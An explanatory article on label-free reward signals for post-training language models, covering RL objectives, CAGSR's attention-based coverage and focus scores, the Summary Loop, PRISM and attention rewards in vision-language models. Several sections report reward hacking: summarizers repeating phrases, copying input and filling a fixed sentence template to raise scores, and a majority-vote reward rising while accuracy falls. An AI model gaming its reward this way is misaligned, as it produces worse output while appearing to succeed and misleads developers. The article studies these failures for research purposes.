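# Reward signals that need no human labels in the post-training of language models

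## What it means to train a language model on a reward without human labels

A label-free reward is a score that a computer calculates for a language model's output without a human rating, human preference or reference answer for that output. Developers use these scores to train a model further after its main training. Some are simple, such as a count of repeated phrases. Others use the model's internals, such as the probability the model gave to each word it wrote. Most of the work on these rewards dates from 2025 and 2026, mainly because asking people is slow and expensive, and gets harder as models improve.

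### The stages of training

A language model takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In pre-training, the model learns to do this across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model can continue almost any document, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training is meant to fix that. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) lists three post-training methods: supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning on human preferences, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

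Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same objective as pre-training but trains on different text. Developers collect prompts with good responses, and the model learns to give those responses a higher probability, token by token. Reinforcement learning (RL) doesn't need the collected responses. The model writes its own responses, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

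*Large Language Model Post-Training*, a survey by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), is organised around this difference. It distinguishes between learning from text that came from elsewhere (off-policy) and learning from text the current model has just produced (on-policy). SFT can teach behaviour that the model would rarely produce on its own. RL trains the model on situations it actually gets into, but can only reinforce behaviour that appears in its samples.

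In practice, post-training recipes mix the two, and the recipes keep changing. According to the RLHF Book's *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, developers in 2022 and 2023 typically used SFT, then trained a reward model, then used RL. In 2025 large-scale RL for reasoning became the main part of the recipe, and in 2026 developers began to train many specialist models and merge them back into one. Any of these recipes could use a label-free reward in its RL stage.

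### The training loop

In RL terms the model is a policy, a probability distribution $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

In each round of training, the program draws a batch of prompts, samples several responses (rollouts) to each, and computes a reward $R(x,y)$ for every rollout. It subtracts a baseline $b(x)$, roughly the reward expected on that prompt, to get the rollout's advantage. It then adjusts the parameters so that rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The next round uses the updated policy.

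Suppose four rollouts on one prompt score 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. Using their mean, 0.5, as the baseline gives advantages of −0.3, −0.1, 0 and +0.4. The update therefore pushes the probability of the last rollout up and the probabilities of the first two down, while the third contributes nothing. *A Self-Supervised Reinforcement Learning Approach for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Kiruluta, Lemos and Burity, 2025) also uses four rollouts per prompt, with 64 prompts per iteration. Its method, CAGSR, rewards attention to the prompt and penalises repetition.

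The policy gradient gives the direction of the adjustment:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\big(R(x,y) - b(x)\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big]$$

Here $J$ is the expected reward. A baseline that depends only on the prompt leaves the average direction unchanged and cuts the noise.

The reward enters this formula only as a number and doesn't have to be differentiated, so it can be a person's rating, the result of running a program or a count of repeated phrases. This is why training on label-free rewards needs no new algorithm. However, a score computed from the policy's own attention weights or output probabilities depends on $\theta$, so each update changes the scoring rule along with the responses, whereas an answer key stays fixed. The derivation in Kiruluta and colleagues leaves out this dependence and treats the reward as fixed.

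Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) limits how much one update can change the model. It maximises $\min(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)A)$, where $\rho$ is the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one and $A$ is the advantage. The objective stops increasing once $\rho$ rises above $1+\epsilon$ for a token with positive advantage, or falls below $1-\epsilon$ for a token with negative advantage. PPO usually takes its baseline from a value network, an extra output that learns to predict the reward. CAGSR also uses a value network for its baseline and sets $\epsilon$ to 0.2.

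Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, drops the value network and compares the rollouts for one prompt with each other. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each rollout's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A prompt on which every rollout gets the same score therefore contributes no reward signal.

The standard objective also holds the policy near its starting point:

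$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big]$$

The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is typically a frozen copy of the model from before RL. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two distributions are, and $\lambda$, which many papers write as $\beta$, sets the price of moving away. This objective has an exact solution, which He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, take as the starting point for their theory of label-free training:

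$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(R(x,y)/\lambda\big)$$

$Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one, so the best policy is the starting policy with each response reweighted according to its reward. Suppose $\lambda = 0.5$ and each response earns a reward of either 1 or 0. If the responses that earn 1 start with 20% of the probability, they end with about 65%. A response that starts with zero probability stays at zero, however good it is. Training therefore depends on base-model coverage, meaning that the starting model already gives good answers some probability. This holds for both human and label-free rewards.

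### Human preferences, known answers and label-free scores

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses or rank several. Developers train a reward model to predict those judgments. The reward model then scores the rollouts, so even RLHF doesn't need a person to score them during training. RLHF can be used for anything people can judge, including helpfulness and tone. Kiruluta and colleagues list its drawbacks as the labelling itself, the further labelling needed for new domains, and disagreement among annotators.

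A ground-truth reward compares the answer with a known correct one, such as the final number in a mathematics problem. RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) covers this and other mechanical checks of correctness, such as running a program. Training cannot exploit errors in a learned reward model, because there isn't one, but somebody has to supply the answer or the test. He et al. credit RLVR with the reasoning performance of DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 and the Qwen3 series, and argue that reliable answers will become scarce as models reach or pass expert level. In their survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri et al. (2026) make the same argument about human supervision in general, because expert annotation is scarce and feedback may carry little information once a model matches its supervisors.

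Human labels are limited in quality as well as supply. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that models can learn to exploit human-designed reward signals and even human judges. It also reports a label-free method that matched or beat human supervision on a range of tasks, including training a general assistant, so human labels do not necessarily set an upper limit on performance.

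A label-free score costs little per response and works on prompts for which nobody has an answer, but it doesn't measure quality directly. Every such score relies on an assumed correlation with quality, for example that the answer most samples agree on is usually right. Where the correlation fails, training still raises the score while the output gets worse, which is called reward hacking. Reward models trained on human preferences have this problem too, but they are at least based on people's judgments of which outputs were better.

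### What a label-free score reads

Label-free scores differ most in the material they are computed from.

| Material | Example | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the response | Penalty for repeated word sequences | Heavy repetition marks bad text |
| Attention weights | Prompt coverage and focus, as in CAGSR | Good responses draw on the important words of the prompt |
| Output probabilities | Low average entropy over next tokens | Confident answers are more often right |
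| Agreement among samples | Majority-vote reward | The commonest answer is more often right |
| Something outside the policy | Program execution, a proof checker, a second model | The check tests what matters |

Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, use attention to draw on earlier text. For each new token, every attention head in every layer gives the tokens available to it nonnegative weights that add up to one, then combines information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. Encoder–decoder models use cross-attention, a separate set of weights over the prompt. In decoder-only models, the usual design for chatbots, a single set covers both the prompt and the response so far. In both designs, a program can record the weights to show which prompt tokens fed into which part of the response. Researchers still dispute how far such a record explains the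 output.

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities or weights is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

If attention is spread evenly over four prompt tokens, its entropy is $\log 4$, about 1.39. With 97% on one token and 1% on each of the others, it is about 0.17. Two easily confused rewards use this same formula. Focus applies it to attention weights and is high when the model draws on a few prompt tokens, while confidence applies it to next-token probabilities and is high when one continuation dominates. A model can have high focus but low confidence if it puts nearly all its attention on one word of the prompt and spreads its probability over hundreds of continuations.

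He et al. divide rewards more coarsely, into intrinsic rewards, which come from the policy itself, and external rewards, which come from unlabelled text or a checking procedure. They regard external rewards as more promising in the long term, since a compiler does not become a weaker check as the model improves. Their tables list fifteen named intrinsic methods, all from 2025, of which five are based on confidence and ten on agreement. None uses attention, so CAGSR is somewhat outside the main line of work, although its coverage and focus scores are intrinsic by the same definition.

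The materials also differ in the computing resources they require. Counting repeated phrases takes almost no computation. Storing attention weights takes a lot of memory when prompts are long and there are several rollouts, as Kiruluta and colleagues note. Agreement requires many samples per prompt and a way to tell when two answers are the same, which is easy for numbers but hard for essays.

A written AI judgment is harder to classify. A model reads the response and writes a verdict, which a program converts into a number. No person has rated the response, so the reward counts as label-free. If a second model judges the response, the score comes from outside the policy. But that judge may itself have been trained with RLHF, in which case the reward indirectly reflects human preferences.

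The reward can also come from prompting the policy to evaluate its own answers, as in *Language Model Self-improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation without External Supervision* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2026). RL from AI feedback (RLAIF) instead collects a model's preferences between answers and then trains a separate reward model on them. In the constitutional variant of RLAIF, the model compares answers against written principles.

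Their case rests on evaluation being easier than generation. They asked FLAN-T5 models to write a sentence using a given set of concepts, and then to judge whether such a sentence used them all. The models with 780 million and 3 billion parameters were 15 percentage points more accurate at evaluating than at writing. The comparison favors evaluation, because guessing answers a yes-or-no question correctly half the time but doesn't produce a correct sentence. The smallest model's evaluation accuracy was 42%, which is below chance.

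### How much human work remains

"No human labels" describes only the reward, and people may have done a great deal of other work on the same model. Lao makes this point about computer vision in *Position* (2026), arguing that people supervise a model whenever they choose which images to collect or what a training objective should ignore. Lao also checked 287 papers with "unsupervised" in their titles from the CVPR vision conference between 2020 and 2025, and found that they relied more and more on models pre-trained elsewhere. Lao proposes that authors disclose which parts of a pipeline are label-free. The same argument applies to language models.

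CAGSR computes the reward for each rollout without labels, but its training still depends on reference responses and human choices. Before any RL, Kiruluta and colleagues fine-tuned their model on the reference responses in their datasets of 10,000 question–answer pairs and 5,000 instruction–response pairs, using 80% of each for training. They also chose the heuristics for identifying important prompt words. They set the weights on coverage, focus and repetition by grid search, which needs some measure of success to compare settings.

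The earlier fine-tuning may matter most. *First SFT, Second RL, Third UPT*, by Wei, Li and colleagues, presents unsupervised post-training as a third stage after SFT and RL, so a model can already have had two rounds of labelled training by then. Such data can contribute a lot even without pre-training. In *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026) fine-tuned randomly initialised models on modern reasoning datasets and got far-from-trivial results on competition mathematics and code. A gain from a label-free reward on top of SFT is therefore weak evidence of what the same reward would do to a base model.

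Prompts also involve human work. For their main experiments, He et al. used DAPO-17k, a set of mathematics problems with known answers, and computed the majority-vote reward without using those answers. But someone had still chosen problems with a clear final answer, which majority voting requires.

Deciding when to stop training can also involve human labels. In those experiments, the majority-vote reward kept rising after accuracy had begun to fall, which the researchers could see because they had labelled test problems. A developer who uses such a test to pick the best checkpoint has used human labels to choose the model, even if the reward used none. The result has a much better claim to be called label-free if the stopping rule is fixed in advance or depends only on quantities that need no labels.

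## Measuring whether a response covers its prompt

Prompt coverage measures how much of a prompt's important content the response addresses, so a fluent answer to a different question should score low. It is different from base-model coverage and from solution coverage, which is the chance that at least one of several sampled answers is correct.

A program can compute prompt coverage from the model's attention weights as it writes, or from the finished text. The attention version needs no second model, but it can't show whether the response used what the model attended to. The text version tests the content more directly, but researchers have had to block several ways of cheating it.

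### Coverage from attention

CAGSR uses the attention version. Kiruluta and colleagues first select the prompt's salient tokens, which a good response should draw on, and name two heuristics for finding them. Inverse document frequency (IDF) scores words by rarity, usually by dividing the number of documents in a collection by the number that contain the word and taking the logarithm, so "the" scores near zero and "Oslo" scores high. Named-entity recognition finds the names of people, places and organisations. Neither heuristic would normally select "not", which can reverse an instruction.

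As the model writes each token, the program records the attention over the prompt in the last few layers, typically one or three, and averages it:

$$\overline{A}_{t,j} = \frac{1}{L'} \sum_{\ell = L-L'+1}^{L} A^{(\ell)}_{t,j}$$

Here $A^{(\ell)}_{t,j}$ is the attention that layer $\ell$ gives to prompt token $j$ at step $t$, $L$ is the number of layers and $L'$ is the number the program averages. Kiruluta and colleagues prefer the last layers because they expect the attention there to reflect meaning better. Coverage is then the average attention per salient token and per step:

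$$\mathrm{coverage}(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|\,|\mathcal{I}_x|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \sum_{j \in \mathcal{I}_x} \overline{A}_{t,j}$$

$\mathcal{I}_x$ is the set of salient tokens and $|y|$ is the length of the response.

In the prompt "How far is the city of Oslo from central Paris", named-entity recognition marks "Oslo" and "Paris" as salient. Each of the ten words counts as one token in this example. If the model gives 0.3 of its attention to "Oslo", 0.3 to "Paris" and 0.05 to each of the other eight words at every step, coverage is (0.3 + 0.3)/2 = 0.3. If it instead gives 0.6 to "Oslo" and nothing to "Paris", with the other eight words unchanged, coverage is (0.6 + 0)/2, also 0.3, even though the second response draws no information directly from "Paris".

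This happens with any prompt. Write $m_t$ for the total attention to salient tokens at step $t$. The formula then reduces to

$$\mathrm{coverage}(x,y) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}_x|} \cdot \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} m_t$$

so only the total matters, and training on coverage gives the model no reason to spread its attention over all the salient tokens. Kiruluta and colleagues suggest weighting the tokens by importance as a refinement, but that could make the neglect worse, because the highest score would then come from putting all the attention on the single heaviest token. Scoring the least-attended salient token would separate the two responses, giving 0.3 for the first and 0 for the second.

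The same expression caps coverage at $1/|\mathcal{I}_x|$, because attention weights add up to one and $m_t$ therefore can't exceed 1. The cap is 0.5 for the Oslo question and 0.05 for a prompt with twenty salient tokens. CAGSR gives coverage a weight of 1.0 on every prompt and, unlike GRPO, doesn't rescale rewards by their spread. The reward therefore encourages coverage least on long, detailed prompts, where a response can leave out the most. Dividing by the response length alone would make the cap 1 for every prompt.

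Uniform attention gives a baseline for coverage. If attention is spread evenly over $n$ prompt tokens, each salient token gets $1/n$, so coverage is $1/n$ however many tokens are salient. For the Oslo question the baseline is 0.1, and both responses score well above it.

An attention weight on a word is also weaker evidence than it looks, because by the time the decoder of an encoder–decoder model attends to the position of "Oslo", the encoder has already mixed in information from the rest of the question, including "Paris". The second response might still contain the right distance, and the first might be nonsense.

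Kiruluta and colleagues present the method as suitable for decoder-only models too, but their experiments used an encoder–decoder model of about 1.3 billion parameters. In a decoder-only model, attention is split between the prompt and the response so far, so the prompt's share can shrink as the response grows. Without rescaling, a long response could score lower than a short one just because it is longer.

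### Earlier terms that track each source word

Coverage terms from the 2010s tracked each source word separately. Tu and colleagues introduced one for machine translation in 2016 because the neural systems of the time skipped some source words and translated others twice. Their model kept a running record of the attention each source word had received, which helped determine where it attended next. This suits translation because nearly every source word needs translating once.

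See and colleagues brought the idea to summarization in 2017 and turned it into a penalty. If $a_{t,j}$ is the attention to source word $j$ at step $t$, and $c_{t,j}$ is the sum of the attention it received at all earlier steps, the penalty at step $t$ is

$$\sum_j \min(a_{t,j},\, c_{t,j})$$

The penalty applies when a model attends again to words it has already attended to. Suppose it answers the Oslo question in two tokens and gives 0.6 of its attention to "Oslo" both times. The penalty at the second step is 1.0, with 0.6 from "Oslo" and 0.05 from each of the eight other words. If the model moves to "Paris" for the second token, the penalty is 0.4, all from the eight other words. CAGSR's coverage is 0.3 in both cases.

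The older penalty wouldn't be enough to fix CAGSR, though. See and colleagues designed that penalty to stop summaries from repeating themselves, and it counts steady attention as repetition. A model that gives each city 0.3 of its attention at both steps therefore also gets a penalty of 1.0.

The penalty did work for its purpose. *The Summary Loop* (Laban, Hsi and colleagues, 2021) reports that it raised the See system's ROUGE-1 score on CNN and Daily Mail news articles from 36.4 to 39.5. ROUGE-1 measures the overlap in single words between a summary and a human-written one. But the system also learned from human-written summaries, so training would still have penalized a model that arranged its attention well but wrote bad summaries. During RL, CAGSR's reward has no such check on the text apart from its penalty on repetition.

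### Coverage from the text: the Summary Loop

Laban and colleagues trained a summarizer with no example summaries at all. Their test of coverage is whether a summary helps a reader fill in words missing from the article:

1. The summarizer, a GPT-2 model, reads an article and writes a summary within a word limit.
2. A program blanks out the fifteen most distinctive words of the article wherever they occur. It ranks words by tf-idf, which multiplies a word's frequency in the article by its rarity elsewhere.
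3. A second model, based on BERT, reads the summary alongside the blanked article and guesses the missing words. The share it gets right is the raw coverage.
4. The same model guesses again with an empty summary, and the program subtracts that share.
5. A third model scores fluency by how probable it finds the summary's wording.
6. The program adds five times the coverage to the fluency score. RL then makes a sampled summary more likely if it beats the summary the model writes by always choosing the most probable next word, and less likely if it falls short.

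The subtraction in step 4 matters because BERT correctly fills in 33% of the blanks without a summary. For example, it can easily guess "Santiago" if "Chile" is still visible near the word "capital". With a human-written summary from the CNN and Daily Mail dataset, BERT correctly fills in 73%, so those summaries have a coverage score of about 0.39.

The score also reflects some paraphrase. Those human summaries average 46 words and score higher than the first 46 words of the article, which score only 0.32 despite being copied exactly. Headlines also score higher than the first ten words of the article. But in a third dataset, Newsroom, the opening words of the article score slightly higher than the 23-word summaries.

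Laban and colleagues trained the blank-filling model before the summarizer, using the first 50 words of each article in place of a summary. They then froze both scoring models, since training them alongside the summarizer could raise the scores without improving the summaries. CAGSR does not separate the scorer from the model being trained, because it computes the score from the policy's own attention.

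| System | Learned from human summaries | ROUGE-1 | Coverage score | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, prompted only | No | 29.3 | not reported | not reported |
| See and colleagues, no penalty | Yes | 36.4 | 0.342 | 55.6 |
| Summary Loop | No | 37.7 | 0.404 | 47.0 |
| See and colleagues, with penalty | Yes | 39.5 | 0.377 | 61.7 |
| First three sentences of the article | No | 40.3 | 0.421 | 84.0 |
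| Bottom-Up (2018) | Yes | 41.2 | 0.378 | 73.9 |
| PEGASUS, large version | Yes | 44.1 | not reported | not reported |

The Summary Loop scored more than eight points higher than the prompted GPT-2, about as well as the supervised systems of 2017 and 2018. It scored well below PEGASUS, a larger model, and below the first three sentences of the article, which are known to be a strong baseline for news. Its coverage score was slightly higher than that of the human summaries, but this is weak evidence that its summaries were better, because it was trained to maximise that score.

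The label-free training was also useful preparation for supervised training. When Laban and colleagues fine-tuned the Summary Loop model on 10% of the human summaries, it scored 38.7, about the same as an ordinary GPT-2 fine-tuned on all of them (38.4).

Accuracy was a weak point of the Summary Loop. Laban labelled 200 summaries without knowing which system had produced each one, and found that 24% of those from the Summary Loop contradicted the article. The rate was 11% for the See system with its penalty and 31% for Bottom-Up. The fill-in-the-blank test catches few such errors, because a summary with the right names in the wrong roles still helps BERT predict the missing names.

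### Tricks the designers had to block

During training the summarizer found several ways to score well with bad summaries. Laban and colleagues added a rule against each:

- It repeated itself. A summary with any repeated three-word sequence loses 2 points.
- It ran into the word limit in the middle of a sentence. A summary without an end marker loses 2 points.
- It settled on one sentence pattern, "X talks with Y about the Z", and filled the slots with keywords from each article, often inaccurately. The program keeps the last 100 summaries, and if one word turns up in the same position in more than half of them, summaries that fit the pattern lose 2 points.

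A typical finished summary scores about 2.6 points (five times 0.404, plus 0.627 for fluency), so one violation removes most of its score. By the end of training, at most 5% of summaries broke any given rule. Summaries that break the third rule look acceptable individually, and the trick is visible only across a batch, so a penalty computed on one response at a time would miss it.

A simpler way to game the reward is to copy the input. Suppose a program blanks out "Oslo" and "Paris" in the earlier question and tests whether the response helps to restore them. A response that mentions only Oslo restores one of the two, so this method catches the omission that the attention formula missed. But a response that repeats the question restores both without answering it. Laban and colleagues observed copying in the first two days of a ten-day run, before the summarizer learned to fit in more content.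 The word limit stopped it from copying the whole article.

Policies do copy when nothing prevents it. Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, released the RL4LMs library and used it to train models on seven language tasks. In one of them, CommonGen, the model must write a sentence that uses every concept in a given set. They used concept coverage, the share of the required concepts that appear in the sentence, only as a test metric. All six rewards they trained on for this task compare the output with reference sentences.

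Even so, a policy that went straight from pre-training to RL learned to repeat parts of its input. Training directly on concept coverage would presumably have made the repetition worse, because a bare list of the concepts gets a full score. Ramamurthy and colleagues attribute the repetition to the KL penalty, which kept the policy close to a starting model that was bad at the task. Supervised training before RL, with the KL penalty measured from the supervised model, reduced the repetition. CAGSR also starts from a supervised model, which may partly explain why it produces usable text.

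### Newer rewards based on reconstruction and topics

An alternative to blanks is to have one model write questions about the document and another try to answer them from the summary. Scialom and colleagues used this method to train summarizers in 2019. Laban and colleagues used blanks instead because good questions were hard to generate and it was unclear how many a fair test needed. That objection is probably weaker now, since current models write far better questions than models did in 2019.

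*Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (2025) uses reconstruction. An encoder model reads part of a learner's record of questions and responses and writes a short summary in plain language. A decoder model sees only the summary and predicts how the learner responded to questions. The decoder's accuracy is the reward for the encoder, which trains with GRPO. The responses to predict may include some that the encoder never saw, such as later ones, so copying the record is a poor strategy. The summary has to capture something about the learner that carries over to new questions. The method needs no human-written summaries, but it does need data with something left to predict, which a single instruction to a chatbot lacks.

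*Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) compares topics instead of words, and adds a length reward to the topic score before GRPO training. The topic score is F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision. Suppose the source documents have five topics, and a summary covers four of them but adds four that don't belong. Recall is 0.8, precision is 0.5 and F1 is about 0.62. Plain coverage, which measures only recall, would be 0.8 even though half of the summary's topics are irrelevant.

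### How PRISM's reward blocks padding

*PRISM* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a reward that explicitly deals with padding. Its monitoring model, also called PRISM, reads the internal activations of another model, Qwen3.5-9B, and writes a bullet list of the instructions that model received, including any that an attacker hid in a document. A judge model compares the bullets with a reference list that Qwen3.5-9B wrote from the original prompt. A human check of 180 reference entries found 176 correct. No person writes a reference for each prompt, although Gressel and colleagues did calibrate the judge against human annotations.

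If the report has $n$ bullets and the reference list has $K$ instructions, the reward is

$$r = \mathrm{Cvg} - 0.4\,\mathrm{Hall} - 0.15\,\max(0,\, n - 1.5K) - 0.15\,\max(0,\, 0.5K - n)$$

$\mathrm{Cvg}$ is the share of the $K$ instructions that the report recovers, and $\mathrm{Hall}$ is the share of its bullets that have no support. The last two terms penalise reports with more than one and a half times as many bullets as instructions, or fewer than half as many. With six instructions, anything from three to nine bullets is free of penalty:

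| Report on six instructions | Coverage | Unsupported share | Length penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six bullets, one per instruction | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Fourteen bullets: all six, plus eight paraphrases | 1.00 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| One bullet that lumps all six together | 1.00 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Six bullets: five correct, one invented | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.77 |

Without the length terms, the first three reports would tie at 1.00. Padding would also raise the score of any report that contained an error, because $\mathrm{Hall}$ is a share of the bullets. For example, adding eight safe paraphrases to a six-bullet report with one invented bullet would lower the invented share from 1/6 to 1/14 and the penalty from 0.07 to 0.03.

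The weights also determine when guessing raises the expected reward. Suppose a report has five correct bullets but is missing the sixth instruction. A correct guess adds 0.17 to the reward and a wrong one subtracts 0.07, so guessing helps on average if the chance of being right is above about 29%. Gressel and colleagues chose this balance deliberately, because an auditor can see and check an invented bullet, whereas nobody notices a missed hidden instruction. A summarizer for medical records would need weights that discourage guessing.

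Compared with supervised training alone, RL with this reward raised average coverage on 1,000 test prompts from 0.691 to 0.767 and lowered the unsupported share from 0.037 to 0.020. That comparison tests the reward as a whole, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the length terms.

### Attention as a reward in vision-language models

Kiruluta and colleagues report that CAGSR did worse without its coverage term, but give no figures. The more detailed tests of attention as a reward come from vision-language models, which take an image along with the text. These tests measure whether rewarding attention to the image makes a model better at using it.

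In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) found that a model's attention to the image faded as it reasoned at length, and that many of its errors were misreadings of the image. Showing the image again at intervals increased attention to it and raised accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points. They therefore had good reason to expect that rewarding attention directly would improve accuracy. They then tried this by training Qwen2.5-VL, a model with 7 billion parameters, using GRPO with rewards for correct answers, correct format and the share of attention on the image.

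With the attention reward, accuracy averaged 51.8% over six benchmarks, compared with 51.6% without it. Accuracy fell by 0.6 points on MathVerse and 0.9 on Geometry3k. The largest gain was 1.6 points on HallusionBench, a test of visual illusions and hallucinations.

The same study tested a reward based on content. GPT-5 wrote twenty short claims about each training image, half of them false. At random points in the model's reasoning, the program inserted a claim and checked whether the model judged it correctly. This reward brought the average to 56.0% and added about half an hour to a training run of nearly 19 hours. Attention was therefore a reasonable indicator of whether the model was using the image, but a poor reward for training. Tian and colleagues suggest that high attention doesn't guarantee effective use of the image, and that pushing it beyond its normal range, roughly 0 to 0.3,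 can disturb what the model has already learned.

Lilienthal, Mukherjee and Horawalavithana (2026), in *Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, used a reward closer to CAGSR's. It treats every non-white pixel of a physics diagram as salient, adds up the final layer's attention to those pixels, divides by their number and averages over the response. They trained two models on 2,000 problems from PhyX, a physics benchmark, and tested them on another 1,000. Accuracy is on a scale from 0 to 1:

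| Rewards in training | Gemma 4 E2B | Molmo2-O 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 0.071 | 0.045 |
| Format and attention | 0.053 | 0.045 |
| Format and correct answer | 0.183 | 0.085 |
| Format, correct answer and attention | 0.171 | 0.097 |

Attention brought no gain on either model without a reward for correct answers, which is the case that matters for label-free training. With that reward, attention came with a small rise on Molmo 2 and a small fall on Gemma 4, both within one standard deviation across training runs.

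Lilienthal and colleagues then ran two controls on Molmo 2, averaging accuracy over PhyX and two other benchmarks. Adding random noise to the attention map before scoring cut accuracy from 0.115 to 0.066 or lower, below the 0.107 the model reached with no attention reward. They conclude that the benefit depends on the model's real attention. A simpler reading is that noise in a reward lowers accuracy, whether or not the real attention map helps.

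The other control, which is more informative, replaced the diagram's non-white pixels with randomly chosen patches of the same total area. Accuracy was 0.121, slightly above the 0.115 for the real diagram, so any effect the attention reward had on Molmo 2 didn't come from directing the model to the part of the image that mattered. CAGSR needs the same control, with randomly chosen prompt tokens in place of the salient ones. If its scores held up, attention to the important words could not explain them.

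## Measuring how focused the model's attention is

Focus measures how strongly the model concentrates its attention on a few prompt tokens. Unlike coverage, it needs no list of important words, so the score doesn't depend on which tokens get the attention. Kiruluta and colleagues include it in CAGSR because they expect a good response to draw on a few highly relevant parts of the prompt rather than all of it.

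### What the formula rewards

Focus uses the same layer-averaged attention as coverage. It is the negative of that attention's entropy, averaged over the response:

$$\mathrm{focus}(x,y) = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} H(\overline{A}_t)$$

Here $H$ is the entropy and $\overline{A}_t$ is the averaged attention at step $t$. Focus reaches its maximum, 0, when a single token gets all the attention at every step. Uniform attention over $n$ prompt tokens gives the minimum, $-\log n$. The ten-word question about Oslo and Paris shows what lies between (entropies in nats, the unit for natural logarithms):

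| Attention over the question | Coverage | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 on every word | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| 0.3 on "Oslo", 0.3 on "Paris", 0.05 on each other word | 0.30 | 1.92 |
| 0.6 on "Oslo", none on "Paris", 0.05 on each other word | 0.30 | 1.50 |
| All on "of" | 0 | 0 |
| All on "Oslo" at half the steps, all on "Paris" at the rest | 0.50 | 0 |

The second and third patterns tie on coverage, so their ranking depends on focus, and the response that neglects "Paris" ranks higher. A response that attends only to "of" gets the best possible focus score. Focus therefore makes sense only when combined with a term that depends on which words matter.

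Some tasks need many parts of the prompt at once. If a model divides its attention equally among $k$ tokens, the entropy is $\log k$, which is 0.69 for two tokens and 3.00 for twenty. A step that compares twenty clauses of a contract therefore scores far worse than a step that reads one, however good the comparison is. But the formula computes entropy separately for each step, so a model can attend to every token in turn without penalty, as in the last row of the table. The measure suits translation, where each output word depends mainly on one or two source words, much better than it suits calculation or comparison.

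The order of averaging and computing entropy also matters. Suppose one attention head attends only to "Oslo" and another only to "Paris". Each has an entropy of 0, but their average puts half the weight on each word and has an entropy of 0.69. The entropy of an average is never lower than the average of the entropies, so a program that averages first penalises heads for attending to different words. Computing each head's entropy before averaging would be better. Kiruluta and colleagues average over layers first, and leave open whether to use one head or an average of several.

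### Whether concentrated attention goes with good responses

Kiruluta and colleagues assert that well-aligned responses have low-entropy attention, but they don't test this directly. They report that CAGSR did worse when they removed the focus term, but again give no figures.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why models break instructions not to mention a particular word, measures attention at the step where the model either obeys or fails. In the group of cases with most of the failures, the forbidden word got 1.1% of the attention when the model failed and 1.2% when it succeeded. The words "Do not" got 0.6% either way. These figures are shares of attention, not entropies, so they don't establish whether focus differs between failures and successes. They do show that a model can follow or break an instruction while giving it almost the same share of attention.

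The relationship may also differ between models. Han, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think*, grouped the tokens of mathematical solutions into learned "concepts" and mapped the attention between them. Correct solutions activated a broader range of links than incorrect ones in a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, while the difference was more selective in the 4-billion-parameter version. If attention to the prompt behaves similarly, a fixed reward for concentration would discourage the broader attention that accompanies correct solutions in the smaller model.

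### The dispute over attention as explanation

Using focus as a reward also relies on the assumption that attention weights reflect how the model produced its output, which researchers have disputed since 2019. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this assumption on BiLSTMs, an older design that reads text in both directions. They argued that if attention explains a prediction, the most heavily weighted words should affect it most, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

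Neither held consistently. The rank correlation between attention and a gradient-based measure of each word's importance was about 0.37 on movie reviews and 0.20 on questions about CNN articles, where 1 would mean identical rankings. In one negative review, the model attended heavily to "waste", but Jain and Wallace found weights that emphasised "was" instead and gave essentially the same prediction. The correlation on movie reviews rose to about 0.65 in a simpler model that didn't mix information between words before applying attention. The higher correlation isn't reassuring, because transformers mix information between words in every layer.

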